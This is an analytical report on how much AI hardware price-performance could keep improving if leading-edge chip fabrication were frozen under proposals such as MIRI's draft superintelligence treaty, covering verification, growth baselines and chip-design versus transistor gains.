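# How far AI hardware could still improve if leading-edge chip fabrication were frozen

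## What a freeze on advanced chip fabrication would stop and what it would leave running

Computing gets cheaper every year for two broad reasons. Chipmakers print smaller transistors, the tiny switches that make up every chip, and engineers find better ways to arrange them. Some proposals to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, would bar the most advanced chip factories from moving to smaller transistors, or close those factories altogether. How much cheaper could computing still get under such a freeze?

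A halt holds only while dangerous AI remains expensive to train, so it depends on how far AI hardware could still improve. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip), according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), and an installation of that size is hard to hide. If the same training run needs fewer chips, less money and less electricity, inspectors have to search for smaller sites, and more people can afford to build one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Summary* of its draft treaty on superintelligence gives this as a reason to restrict hardware research as well as large training runs. MIRI advocates a halt, and Barnett works there.

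MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored, partly because 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own that many. If compute per dollar rose tenfold, the same capacity would cost about $50,000, and many more people could afford it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two rival countries stop advancing their AI but keep installing chips. The more chips a country has, the sooner it can reach the frozen frontier if it decides to cheat. In the paper's example, the lagging country needs 12 months to catch up when the pause begins but only 5.74 months two years later. After month 18.9, the monitoring that would deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. These figures are illustrative rather than forecasts, because the model assumes that installed compute doubles every six months. Installed compute also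 grows when factories ship more chips, so it can rise quickly even if price-performance, the computing a dollar buys, does not improve. A fabrication freeze could slow growth in both, but by different amounts depending on what it forbids.

### How an AI chip is made, and who controls each step

An AI chip starts as a design, in which engineers decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, which number formats those units will handle and how data will reach them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips but owns no fabrication plants, or fabs. It nearly always sends its designs to a fab owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC.

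The fab prints the design onto a silicon wafer by lithography. A machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, chemicals carve the pattern into the wafer, and the fab repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. Shorter wavelengths print finer features. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), with a wavelength of 193 nanometres in the best of them. Newer machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), at 13.5 nanometres. A fab with only DUV machines can still print very fine patterns by splitting one layer into several exposures, but each extra pass takes time and adds a risk of misalignment. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines.

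Engineers call each generation of chip manufacturing a process node and name it by a size, such as 28 nm or 5 nm, that no longer matches any particular length on the chip. A newer node packs more transistors into the same area, and each transistor uses less energy. "Leading-edge" here means 5 nm and below, where in practice a fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. An "older node" is any node above 5 nm whose factories would keep running under the freeze.

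This process produces the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The die would be idle much of the time without fast memory beside it, so AI chips also carry stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which come from two or three companies. Advanced packaging joins the logic die and the memory stacks so closely that they work almost as one chip. Other firms then test the package and build it into servers with networking, power and cooling.

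Several of these steps depend on only a few firms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of MIRI's draft, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90 percent. It also says that most AI chips are made on versions of TSMC's 5 nm node, which probably only two or three plants support. These are MIRI's own figures from 2025, and the market has changed since. A later revision of the text acknowledges that China has an emerging supply chain that produces some notable AI chips. The exact shares are more open to dispute than the general point that there are only a few firms at each bottleneck.

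Barnett thinks a quite different way of making chips is unlikely to get around the bottleneck in the near term, because new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature. This makes a workaround less of a concern for a five-year halt than for a thirty-year one.

### The hardware provisions of the MIRI agreement

MIRI's draft agreement, first published in November 2025, is a useful test case because it spells out rules for hardware. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs and gather AI chips into monitored data centres. Article VI covers chip production and Article VIII covers research.

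Article VI would let production continue, with inspectors following each new AI chip from the fabrication of its logic die and memory until it was in a declared data centre. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could. Transfers of finished chips between member states would have a presumption of approval, but every transfer of chipmaking machines would need the consent of the coalition's Executive Council, which at first means both Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues justify the stricter rule on the grounds that an AI chip lasts a few years, while manufacturing capacity can produce chips for many, and that a country might join the agreement, build up a supply chain and then withdraw.

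The Council could also cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year, allowing enough to replace ageing chips and support modest growth, to prevent a stockpile that would let a country leave and race ahead. The cap would not directly limit the performance of each chip. If designers kept improving their chips, computing speed per chip would continue to rise, although scarcity might raise prices and reduce how much buyers benefit. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no such cap.

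If monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible, the coalition could ban all production of new AI chips, a harsher option that appears only in the commentary. Scher and colleagues prefer to let production continue, because a ban would give up the benefits of using the chips for permitted purposes.

Article VIII adds two kinds of hardware work to its list of restricted research: any advance in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or their components, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. MIRI argues for restricting both mainly because they would make verification harder. Inspectors can track new chips because so few plants can make them, and a simpler manufacturing method would remove that limit. More efficient chips would make a data centre easier to hide because it would draw less electricity for the same computing.

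The argument that more efficient chips would make secret data centres easier to hide has some force. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the capacity of 10,000 H100 chips), and power draw is one of the signs they would look for. A chip that performs twice as many operations per watt halves the power draw of a site with a given capacity. Whether a secret project is affordable depends instead on operations per dollar, which tends to improve alongside operations per watt, but not necessarily at the same pace.

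A "Restricted" activity would also not necessarily be banned. The coalition's technical body would classify each one as either "Controlled", which may continue under monitoring, or "Banned". MIRI's commentary describes chip-design research as banned, but the treaty text would let officials permit some of it. How much design progress continues would therefore depend on decisions that nobody has made yet.

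### Three freezes that an estimate must keep apart

People who discuss "freezing chip manufacturing" can mean quite different rules, and the rules leave different amounts of progress behind.

(a) A node freeze: fabs keep producing at today's best node but may not advance beyond it.

(b) A leading-edge shutdown: production at 5 nm and below stops, and only older nodes run.

(c) A coalition freeze: either rule binds the members of an agreement while some fabs stay outside it.

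| Freeze | What stops | What can still raise compute per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Node freeze | Any node beyond today's best | Moving AI chips to the best existing node; better chip design; better packaging and memory; cheaper production at an unchanged node; a quite different way of making chips |
| (b) Leading-edge shutdown | Production at 5 nm and below | Better designs for older nodes; packaging many older dies together; better memory, if the rule exempts memory fabs; cheaper production at older nodes; a quite different kind of chip that older fabs can make |
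| (c) Coalition freeze | The same as (a) or (b), but only among members | The routes open under (a) or (b), plus anything that fabs outside the coalition achieve, new nodes included |

The node freeze is the closest match to what MIRI proposes for factories, since production continues while research into better fabrication is restricted. AI chips could still improve under this freeze if they trail the best node when it begins, because designers could move them to that node without anyone inventing a new process. When MIRI wrote its draft, most AI chips came from the 5 nm family, although TSMC was already making phone processors at 3 nm. The gain from catching up is available only once, but an estimate that assumes AI chips already use the best node will leave it out.

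Under a leading-edge shutdown, new chips would at first be worse than those already in data centres. Their transistors would be larger and use more power, and designers would need some time to make up the difference. Existing leading-edge chips would remain in use until they wore out. Forecasting progress under a shutdown therefore requires estimating both the initial drop and the rate of improvement afterwards, whereas for a node freeze the rate is mostly enough.

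Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, outline a plan of this type, called a "Chip Production Moratorium". They argue that it might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or algorithm research, provided governments act early enough. Timing matters a great deal because a moratorium would not affect chips that factories have already shipped, and they cite forecasts that AI-relevant compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

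Their description also leaves the scope of the rule unclear. In one place the plan pauses production of all new AI compute, and in another it bans only the production of new cutting-edge chips. Under the narrower rule, a company could legally build AI chips at 7 nm or 14 nm. The broader rule would make the moratorium resemble MIRI's fallback of banning AI chips outright, which is stricter than freeze (b). The draft agreement counts AI chips as a subset of "advanced" chips, a class that extends back to the 28 nm node, so a total ban would also remove most of the older-node route.

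Outsiders can check a shutdown more easily than a node freeze. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for verifying a fab shutdown as ready now, because satellites and electricity monitoring can show whether a plant is running. They rate the technology for detecting new fab construction as ready too. In their view, inspecting a working fab to confirm that it makes only permitted chips in permitted numbers still needs significant effort, as does controlling equipment and materials. The drawback of a shutdown is that it would also stop production of phone processors and the many other products that leading-edge fabs make. A government could spare those products by banning only AI chips, which inspectors can recognise by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised matrix-multiplication units. But the fabs would then keep running, and checking them would again require inspectors inside.

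The effect of a coalition freeze depends on how good outside fabs are compared with what members still allow themselves. Suppose an outside country can make 7 nm chips with DUV machines. Under a node freeze, its chips are worse than the ones members still make, and its progress does not improve the world's best price-performance until it catches up. Under a leading-edge shutdown, the same country may have the best new chips in the world from the first day. Gaps in membership therefore matter more under the stricter rule. MIRI's draft addresses this with a presumption that members will refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, and Barnett thinks that diplomatic and economic pressure, or the threat of force, might manage a small number of non-complying states. Such pressure can slow an outside fab, but the fab would still have the machines it already owns.

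Chip design matters in all three versions of the freeze. A freeze that applies only to fabs leaves designers free to keep getting more computing out of the same transistors each year, and under a node freeze this may well be the largest route still open. A treaty that also bans better designs closes that route, at least on paper. Design work is hard to police directly because it needs only engineers and computers, but a design is useless until it is manufactured, so inspectors could enforce the ban by allowing fabs to make only authorised designs. Fabs outside the coalition would not be bound by this restriction. The estimate of hardware improvement under the MIRI agreement as written should therefore be lower than under a fab-only freeze, by roughly the amount design contributes, minus the gains from designs that officials permit or outside fabs can build.

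## Choosing a measure and a baseline: how fast compute per dollar rises without a freeze

Estimating how much a freeze would slow AI hardware requires knowing how fast the hardware improves without one. Published estimates of growth in compute per dollar range from about 30% to about 70% a year, even though they cover overlapping sets of chips. Most of the gap comes from differences in what they measure.

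### How the number format changes the rate

AI chips can store numbers with more or fewer bits. Thirty-two bits used to be standard, but AI training has largely moved to 16 or fewer, and the newest chips also support 4-bit numbers. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, so a chip can do more calculations at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) notes that halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed.

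How much a new generation of chips appears to improve can depend heavily on the number format used to measure speed. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's H100 cost $30,000 in 2023, and *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prices the B200, from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, at $40,000. At 16 bits, the H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second and the B200 about 2,250 trillion, so a dollar spent on the B200 buys 1.7 times as much speed. At the shortest format each chip handles, 8 bits for the H100 and 4 for the B200, the speeds are roughly 1,980 and 9,000 trillion, and a dollar buys 3.4 times as much. The two chips reached the market about two years apart, so speed per dollar grew 31% a year by the first comparison and 85% a year by the second.

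The higher figure is a poor guide to the future because designers can drop from 8 bits to 4 only once. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, has the same problem. One version gives a thousandfold gain between 2016 and 2024, but it compares the older chip's 16-bit speed with the B200's 4-bit speed and counts a feature that skips zeros in the data. With both chips at 16 bits and without that feature, the gain is about 118-fold. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that number formats can keep shrinking.

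### Peak speed, servers and inflation

Nearly all the long-run series use the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets. Real training runs achieve perhaps 20% to 70% of peak, according to a 2023 study of AI hardware by Epoch AI. Using peak speeds does not affect the growth rate if that fraction stays constant. But the fraction may be falling, because chips spend more time waiting for data when their peak speed grows faster than their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can fetch data. The same study found that peak speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth took about four years to double.

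Achieved performance can also rise much faster than peak. *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs* (Bacudo, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that its GB300 systems cut the cost of generating text by up to 35 times compared with the H100's generation. By Epoch's measure, the GB300's peak performance per dollar is only 2.3 times the H100's. Nvidia's figure is a best case for running a finished model with very quick responses, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of training.

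The price of a result is an even worse measure for this purpose. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. Better algorithms and better chips both contribute to that decline, and a fabrication freeze would not affect the algorithms.

A chip also needs a server. IntuitionLabs, which compiles third-party price guides, puts a single H100 at $25,000 to $31,000 in August 2026 and an eight-GPU server at $250,000 to $320,000, or $31,000 to $40,000 per GPU. Epoch AI's series on leading data-centre hardware divides the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight and adjusts for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry. Many other series count the chip alone. Including the server raises the cost in any one year but changes the growth rate only if server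 costs rise or fall relative to chip prices.

Adjusting for inflation makes little difference over short periods. Epoch's most recent series grows 49% a year after adjustment for consumer prices and 45% without it. No price index is obviously correct. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses consumer prices because they reflect what else the money could have bought.

Two figures of "30% a year" can also describe quite different rates if one is a rise in performance per dollar and the other is a fall in cost. Zheng and colleagues fit a trend to Epoch's hardware data and find that the cost of 16-bit speed falls by 30% a year. A dollar then buys 1/0.7 times as much speed as it did a year earlier, which is a rise of 43%.

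### What an operation costs on an H100

The lifetime cost of a chip's work comes from a simple formula:

cost per operation = (purchase price + power × hours × electricity price) / operations delivered

An H100 draws about 0.7 kW, so it consumes about 24,500 kWh over four years of continuous use (35,040 hours). At $0.08 per kWh, the rate Zheng and colleagues assume, that electricity costs about $2,000, or 6% of the chip's $31,000 purchase price.

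At its peak 16-bit speed the chip would perform 1.25 × 10²³ operations in that time. At 40% of peak it would perform 5 × 10²², or about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would then cost about $6.6 million in chips and power. The same run would cost about $13 million at 20% of peak and less than $4 million at 70%. The share of peak speed achieved therefore affects the cost far more than the price of electricity does.

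But the 6% is too low, because it counts only the chip's power. According to IntuitionLabs, a server with eight B200 GPUs draws up to 14.3 kW, or 1.8 kW per GPU, of which the B200 itself uses only about 1 kW. If the ratio of server power to chip power is the same for the H100, an H100 server draws 1.25 kW per GPU. Zheng and colleagues multiply hardware power by 1.4 to allow for cooling and losses in power delivery, which brings the total to 1.75 kW. For consistency, the last row below also uses the price of a server.

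| What the estimate counts | Purchase price per H100 | Electricity over four years | Electricity as a share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip only | $31,000 | $2,000 | 6% |
| Chip, plus cooling and power delivery | $31,000 | $2,700 | 9% |
| One-eighth of a server, plus cooling and power delivery | $40,000 | $4,900 | 12% |

Even in the last row, the purchase price makes up almost nine-tenths of the total. Doubling the chip's energy efficiency at the same price would cut the cost of an operation by only 5% or 6%. Series that leave out electricity are therefore a fair guide to what computing costs at today's prices.

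### Price or production cost

Unlike production cost, a chip's purchase price includes the seller's profit, so the choice between them can greatly change a comparison. Google designs its TPU chips mainly for its own data centres, and Epoch values them at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners. It values Nvidia's GB300 at what customers pay. On this basis, the TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and the GB300 gives 2.3 times as much. Epoch acknowledges that this difference in valuation favours Google's chips.

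Prices can also change when the technology does not. Epoch's estimate of the H100's price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, so performance per dollar rises in a series based on prices even though the chip is the same. The price guides for August 2026 suggest little decline since then, and perhaps a rise.

The right measure depends on who might break the halt. A company buying chips pays the market price, while a government with its own fabs pays something closer to production cost. Production cost is also the better guide to what frozen factories could achieve, because scarcity under a freeze could push prices away from it. But chip companies rarely publish their costs, and nearly all the long-run data are prices, so a baseline has to use prices.

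Using production cost would also make electricity more important. If a state could make a chip like the H100 for $6,000, the $2,700 of electricity in the second row of the table would equal almost half the cost of the chip.

### How fast performance per dollar has risen

In 2022, Epoch AI combined two datasets covering 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and divided each chip's 32-bit speed by its price. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). Among the 26 GPUs in the data that researchers had used for notable machine-learning systems, it doubled every 2.07 years, but with a wider interval of 1.54 to 3.13. Epoch suspected that laboratories had been choosing better GPUs over time, so it preferred a figure of about 2.5 years for the hardware itself.

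That study is now mainly of historical interest. Its data end before the H100, and its 32-bit speeds leave out tensor cores, the matrix-multiplying units that Nvidia introduced in 2017 and that AI training now depends on.

Epoch's later work focuses more on AI chips. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit speed per chip grew by 36% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues give Epoch's rate for performance per dollar as 30% a year. It makes sense that this rate is lower, because leading chips have also become more expensive. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that energy efficiency rose by 40% a year.

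These figures date from before Blackwell chips went on sale. Blackwell's energy efficiency looks a little disappointing. Zheng and colleagues' figure for the B200 is 0.44 joules per trillion 16-bit operations, compared with about 0.7 for the H100. Efficiency therefore rose 60% in roughly two years, while growth of 40% a year would have nearly doubled it. However, one generation is too little evidence to show that the trend has slowed.

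The trend in compute per dollar has held and may have sped up. For 24 AI chips, Epoch divides the total performance of the chips sold each quarter by the total spent on them. This ratio grew by 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then about 100% a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The data cover just one full change of generation, so the average depends heavily on where the series begins and ends.

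There are two reasons to think 49% overstates the underlying rate. First, the average depends on which chips people bought as well as how good the chips were. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, gives less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Its share of spending fell from about a tenth in early 2025 to almost none by the end of the year, which raised the average without any chip getting better.

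The other is the number format. Epoch tries to remove its effect by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits, so that a chip doesn't score higher just for running twice as fast on numbers half as long. This works for the B200, but the 4-bit speed of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips is about three times their 8-bit speed rather than double. Epoch puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of Nvidia's P100 from 2016, but its table of chip speeds implies about 130 times at 16 bits. Refitting the quarterly sales data with the GB300 counted at its 16-bit speed would lower the growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year.

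Del Sozzo and colleagues get almost the same number with a different method. They find that 16-bit performance per dollar grew by 41% a year, before adjusting for inflation, across Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They dropped about a third of the chips because they could not find reliable prices for them. They attribute the gap between their result and Epoch's 30% partly to Epoch's wider range of devices, some seldom used, and partly to Epoch analysing tensor cores separately.

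But the 41% includes two one-off gains from new hardware features. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the trend counts earlier chips at their 32-bit speed, and tensor cores arrived a year later. The rate is lower among chips that have both features. Zheng and colleagues put the V100, Nvidia's first chip with tensor cores, at $92 per trillion 16-bit operations per second and the B200 at $16 to $18. That is a five- to sixfold improvement in about seven years, or a little under 30% a year.

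| Source | Chips | Number format | Yearly growth in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 study | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% |
| Epoch AI's later rate, as given by Del Sozzo and colleagues | About 170 AI chips and GPUs | 16-bit | 30% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit, or 32-bit for the oldest chips | 41% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-centre GPUs | 16-bit | 43% |
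| Zheng and colleagues | Data-centre GPUs | Shortest format on each chip | 69% |
| Epoch AI, sales data | 24 AI chips, 2023–2025 | Speed multiplied by bits | 49% |

Better value for money accounts for less than half of the recent growth in computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power as it did a year earlier, spending must grow by roughly two-thirds a year.

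A sensible baseline for growth in 16-bit peak performance per dollar is therefore 30% to 40% a year. The lower end describes chips that already have tensor cores, and the upper end includes some of the one-off gains. The 49% figure is closer to what buyers have experienced since 2023. The choice of rate matters little over a year or two but a lot over a long freeze. Ten years of growth multiplies compute per dollar by 14 at 30%, by 29 at 40%, and by 54 at 49%.

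## Separating gains from chip design and gains from better transistors

The 30% to 40% annual growth in performance per dollar comes from both better transistors and better chip design. A node freeze would stop only the transistor improvements, so the next step is to estimate how fast AI chips would have improved if their transistors had stayed the same.

### The accelerator wall

An accelerator is a chip built for one kind of work, such as graphics or neural networks. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, write an accelerator's improvement over an older chip as a product:

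total gain = transistor-driven gain × chip specialization return

Suppose a new chip is ten times as fast as an old one, and better transistors alone would have made it five times as fast. The chip specialization return is then 2, because the designers got twice as much speed out of the same physical resources. A return of 1 means better transistors explain the whole improvement.

Anyone can look up the total gain, but the transistor part needs a model. Fuchs and Wentzlaff built theirs from the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. They took the speed and energy use of a transistor at each node from published scaling equations. They then fitted a curve that estimates how many transistors a chip has:

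transistors = 4.99 × 10⁹ × (die area / node²)^0.877

Area is in square millimetres and the node in nanometres. The exponent is below 1 because designers find it harder to fill a large chip completely. The model also limits how many transistors can switch at once under a given power budget. Without that limit, an 800 mm² chip at 5 nm could do about 1,000 times the work of a 25 mm² chip at 45 nm. With a limit of 800 watts, it could do about 300 times the work.

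The formula is reasonably accurate for a chip that came out later. It predicts 106 billion transistors for the H100, which has an 814 mm² die made on a version of TSMC's 5 nm node, compared with the actual 80 billion.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff applied the model to four kinds of work:

| Work and chips | Total gain in speed | Chip specialization return |
|---|---|---|
| Video decoding on dedicated chips, 2006–2017 | Up to 64× | Below 1 for the fastest chips |
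| Five games on GPUs, 2011–2017 | 4× to 6× | 0.95 to 1.44 |
| Games across GPU designs from 65 nm to 16 nm | 13× to 16× | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Bitcoin mining on dedicated chips, per mm² | About 600× | About 2 |
| Image-recognition networks on FPGAs | 24× for one network, 9× for another | Up to 6 |

Only FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture, gave large returns. Even there, the fastest designs got their last gains from using more of the chip.

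Fuchs and Wentzlaff argue from these results that design gains run out soon after transistors stop improving. There are only so many ways to arrange a calculation on a fixed number of transistors, and engineers can gain from finding a good one only once. On the blog Computer Architecture Today, they write that "optimization gains are non-recurring." Moving to a new type of chip brings a large jump, as when Bitcoin miners left ordinary processors for dedicated chips, but the return from design hardly rose after that. Running more copies of a circuit in parallel doesn't avoid the limit, because every copy needs transistors.

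This argument has two limitations. First, Fuchs and Wentzlaff treated AI as an exception because returns for neural networks were still rising when they wrote, and their data on these covered four years of FPGAs, with no GPUs or Google TPUs. Second, their chips come from a period when designers rarely had long to work with one node. Bitcoin miners, for example, went from 110 nm to 28 nm in 15 months. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that the first GPU designs on a new node usually had a lower return than the last ones on the old node, and that the return recovered as the node matured. A freeze would give designers as much time as they wanted, so past returns could understate what they would achieve.

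### Nvidia's AI chips since 2017

The same calculation can be simplified for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs by ignoring the power limit and treating the increase in transistor count multiplied by the increase in clock speed as the transistor-driven gain. Nvidia's specifications list 21 billion transistors and 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the V100 (2017), and 208 billion transistors and 2,250 trillion such operations per second for the B200 (2024). The B200's clock speed is about a fifth higher.

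Speed rose 18-fold over seven years. Transistors and clock speed account for a factor of 12, which leaves a factor of 1.5 from chip design, or about 6% a year. Clock speed also depends partly on design, and attributing all of the clock speed gain to design raises the figure to 9% a year.

The return varied between generations. It was about 1.05 from the V100 to the A100, 1.7 from the A100 to the H100, and 0.9 from the H100 to the B200, so the B200 does slightly less 16-bit work per transistor than the H100.

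This is close to what Fuchs and Wentzlaff would have predicted, except for the gain from shorter number formats. At 4 bits, the B200 performs 9,000 trillion operations per second, 72 times the V100's 16-bit speed, and the return rises from 1.5 to 6. Shorter formats account for a factor of four of the speedup. They have been the largest source of design progress in AI chips since 2017, but each provides only a one-time gain.

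### Comparisons at the same node

A cleaner test is to compare two generations of chips made on the same node. Nvidia used TSMC's 28 nm node for more than four years, so its graphics chips from that period are a small natural experiment in the effects of a freeze. Nvidia released the Kepler design in 2012 and its successor, Maxwell, in 2014, and claimed that Maxwell had twice Kepler's performance per watt.

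The GTX 680 and the GTX 980 were the leading Kepler and Maxwell cards at their launches. The GTX 980 draws 165 watts, compared with 195 for the GTX 680, so twice the performance per watt means 1.7 times the performance. Because the GTX 980's die is 35% larger and its launch price was 10% higher, it delivers only 1.25 times the performance per square millimetre and about 1.5 times the performance per dollar.

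Google's TPU v2 and TPU v3, announced a year apart, both use a 16 nm node. Peak speed rose from 46 to 123 trillion operations per second, on a die only about 6% larger. Google doubled the number of matrix units and raised the clock speed by a third, which increased power from 280 to 450 watts per chip and required liquid cooling. Google only rented the chips out, in groups of four, at $4.50 an hour for v2 and $8 for v3. At those prices, v3 provided 1.5 times as much peak computing per dollar.

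The H100 and B200 are made on closely related versions of one TSMC node family. Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally, describes the B200 as two dies working as one chip, each about as large as a lithography machine can print (*DL Efficiency Through Technology*, 2024). The H100's single die is nearly as large, so most of the B200's extra speed comes from having twice the silicon.

| Change of chip | Years apart | Speed per chip | Per mm² | Per watt | Per dollar |
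|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 680 to GTX 980, using Nvidia's claim | 2.5 | 1.7× | 1.25× | 2× | 1.5× |
| TPU v2 to TPU v3, 16-bit | 1 | 2.7× | 2.5× | 1.7× | 1.5× (rental) |
| H100 to B200, 16-bit | 2 | 2.3× | 1.1× | 1.6× | 1.7× |
| H100 to B200, shortest format on each | 2 | 4.5× | 2.3× | 3.2× | 3.4× |

Speed per square millimetre is the best guide to progress under a freeze, because a frozen fab can process only a limited area of silicon. It rose by about 9% a year from Kepler to Maxwell and by about 7% a year from the H100 to the B200. The TPU v3 improved much faster, but through a one-time correction. Google was revising its first chip for training, which had left a good deal of room for more arithmetic circuits.

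The gains per dollar are larger and harder to interpret. A B200 buyer gets twice the silicon and more memory for a third more money, which better circuit design cannot explain. Silicon makes up a small part of the H100's price, so Nvidia could add a second die and charge much less than double. Buyers benefit if prices fall towards the cost of production, but the fall ends when the profit margin is gone. In both Nvidia comparisons, energy efficiency improved faster than speed per area, but electricity is too small a share of the cost for this to make computing much cheaper.

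### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

Nvidia has its own account of how much design contributed. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, compared the speed at which single Nvidia chips run finished AI models, from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X in 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. He divided the gain into four factors:

- number format: 16×
- complex instructions: 12.5×
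- better manufacturing, from 28 nm to 5 nm: 2.5×
- sparsity: 2×

The factors multiply to 1,000, close to the actual speed ratio of 1,015. A year later, Dally extended the list to the B200, which runs at 20,000 trillion operations per second. He raised the factor for number format to 32× and the one for manufacturing to 3×, and added a factor of 2× for the second die. The revised factors multiply to 4,800, while the actual ratio is about 5,100.

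The H100 has 11 times as many transistors as the K20X and a clock 2.5 times as fast. By Fuchs and Wentzlaff's method, the transistor-driven gain is about 28×. Dividing the total gain of 1,000× by this leaves a return of 36×. A node freeze would therefore matter more than if manufacturing had contributed only 2.5×.

The two accounts differ because Dally counts a design idea's full effect on speed, including the part that needed more transistors. Tensor cores are a design idea, but Nvidia could not have put as many of them on a chip with 7 billion transistors. Without the extra transistors that newer nodes provided, the same ideas would have produced a smaller gain.

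The gain attributed to number format also depends on how it is counted. The Next Platform, a trade publication, attributes only 4× to number format in its report of the same talk, because the bits fell from 32 to 8, and 100× to architecture. Dividing the 36× return by 2× for sparsity and 4× for number format leaves 4.5× for other design changes. Using Dally's figure of 16× for number format instead leaves about 1.1×.

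Nvidia has also nearly used up the gains from complex instructions. A processor spends energy fetching an instruction, decoding it and collecting the numbers it works on. Dally puts this overhead at 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The K20X's generation spent that much on overhead for a single multiplication and addition, which took only about 1.5 picojoules. A tensor core instruction has the same overhead but performs a whole block of multiplications, which take 110 picojoules or more. In the most efficient case Dally lists, the overhead is 16% of the energy for the arithmetic, so removing it completely would save about a seventh of the total.

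Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Since the A100, Nvidia's chips have been able to run twice as fast if two out of every four weights (the numbers a model learns) are zero. Dally's figure of 4,000 trillion operations per second for the H100 assumes this, and the speed without it is 2,000 trillion. Removing half the weights also makes a model a little worse. *Compression Scaling Laws* (Frantar, Evci and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by training language models with some of their weights set to zero. A model with half its weights removed performed like a full model 0.87 times its original size, and one with three-quarters removed performed like a full model 0.62 times its original size. A doubling of speed is therefore worth about 1.7×, and a quadrupling about 2.5×. Nvidia's two-in-four pattern is stricter than the one used for these measurements, and gave worse results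 in a test on a small model.

### Why short numbers are cheap, and why the savings end

A circuit multiplies two numbers much as people do on paper, multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other and adding up the results. Two 32-bit whole numbers need 32 × 32 = 1,024 one-bit products, and two 8-bit numbers need 64. The circuit's size and energy use therefore fall roughly with the square of the number of bits. Dally reports that in a 45 nm process, a 32-bit multiplier takes up 3,495 square micrometres and uses 3.1 picojoules, while an 8-bit one takes up 282 square micrometres and uses 0.2 picojoules. The 8-bit multiplier is about 12 times smaller and uses about 15 times less energy.

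AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, which, like scientific notation, have a few significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. To multiply two of these numbers, a circuit multiplies their significant digits and adds their exponents. Adding the exponents takes little circuitry. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits and a 16-bit one has 11, so moving from 32 to 16 bits reduces the number of one-bit products from 576 (24 × 24) to 121 (11 × 11), a factor of 4.8. In Dally's figures, the 32-bit multiplier has 4.7 times the area of the 16-bit one.

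The common 4-bit format has two significant bits. Ignoring the sign, it can represent only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Multiplying two of these numbers takes four one-bit products, so the multiplier can hardly get any smaller.

Other parts of the circuit shrink much less. The chip has to add up thousands of products, and the running total needs more bits than the inputs or small errors will accumulate. *MX-Like Tensor Core for LLM Inference with NPU Integration* (2026) reports that the adding-up stage takes up 39% to 66% of the arithmetic circuit's area. Its 4-bit design is only 14% smaller than its 8-bit one, although it uses 41% less power. Very short numbers also need extra bits to cover a wide enough range. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, so a 4-bit number takes up 4.5 bits. The same scale factor would make a 2-bit number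 25% larger.

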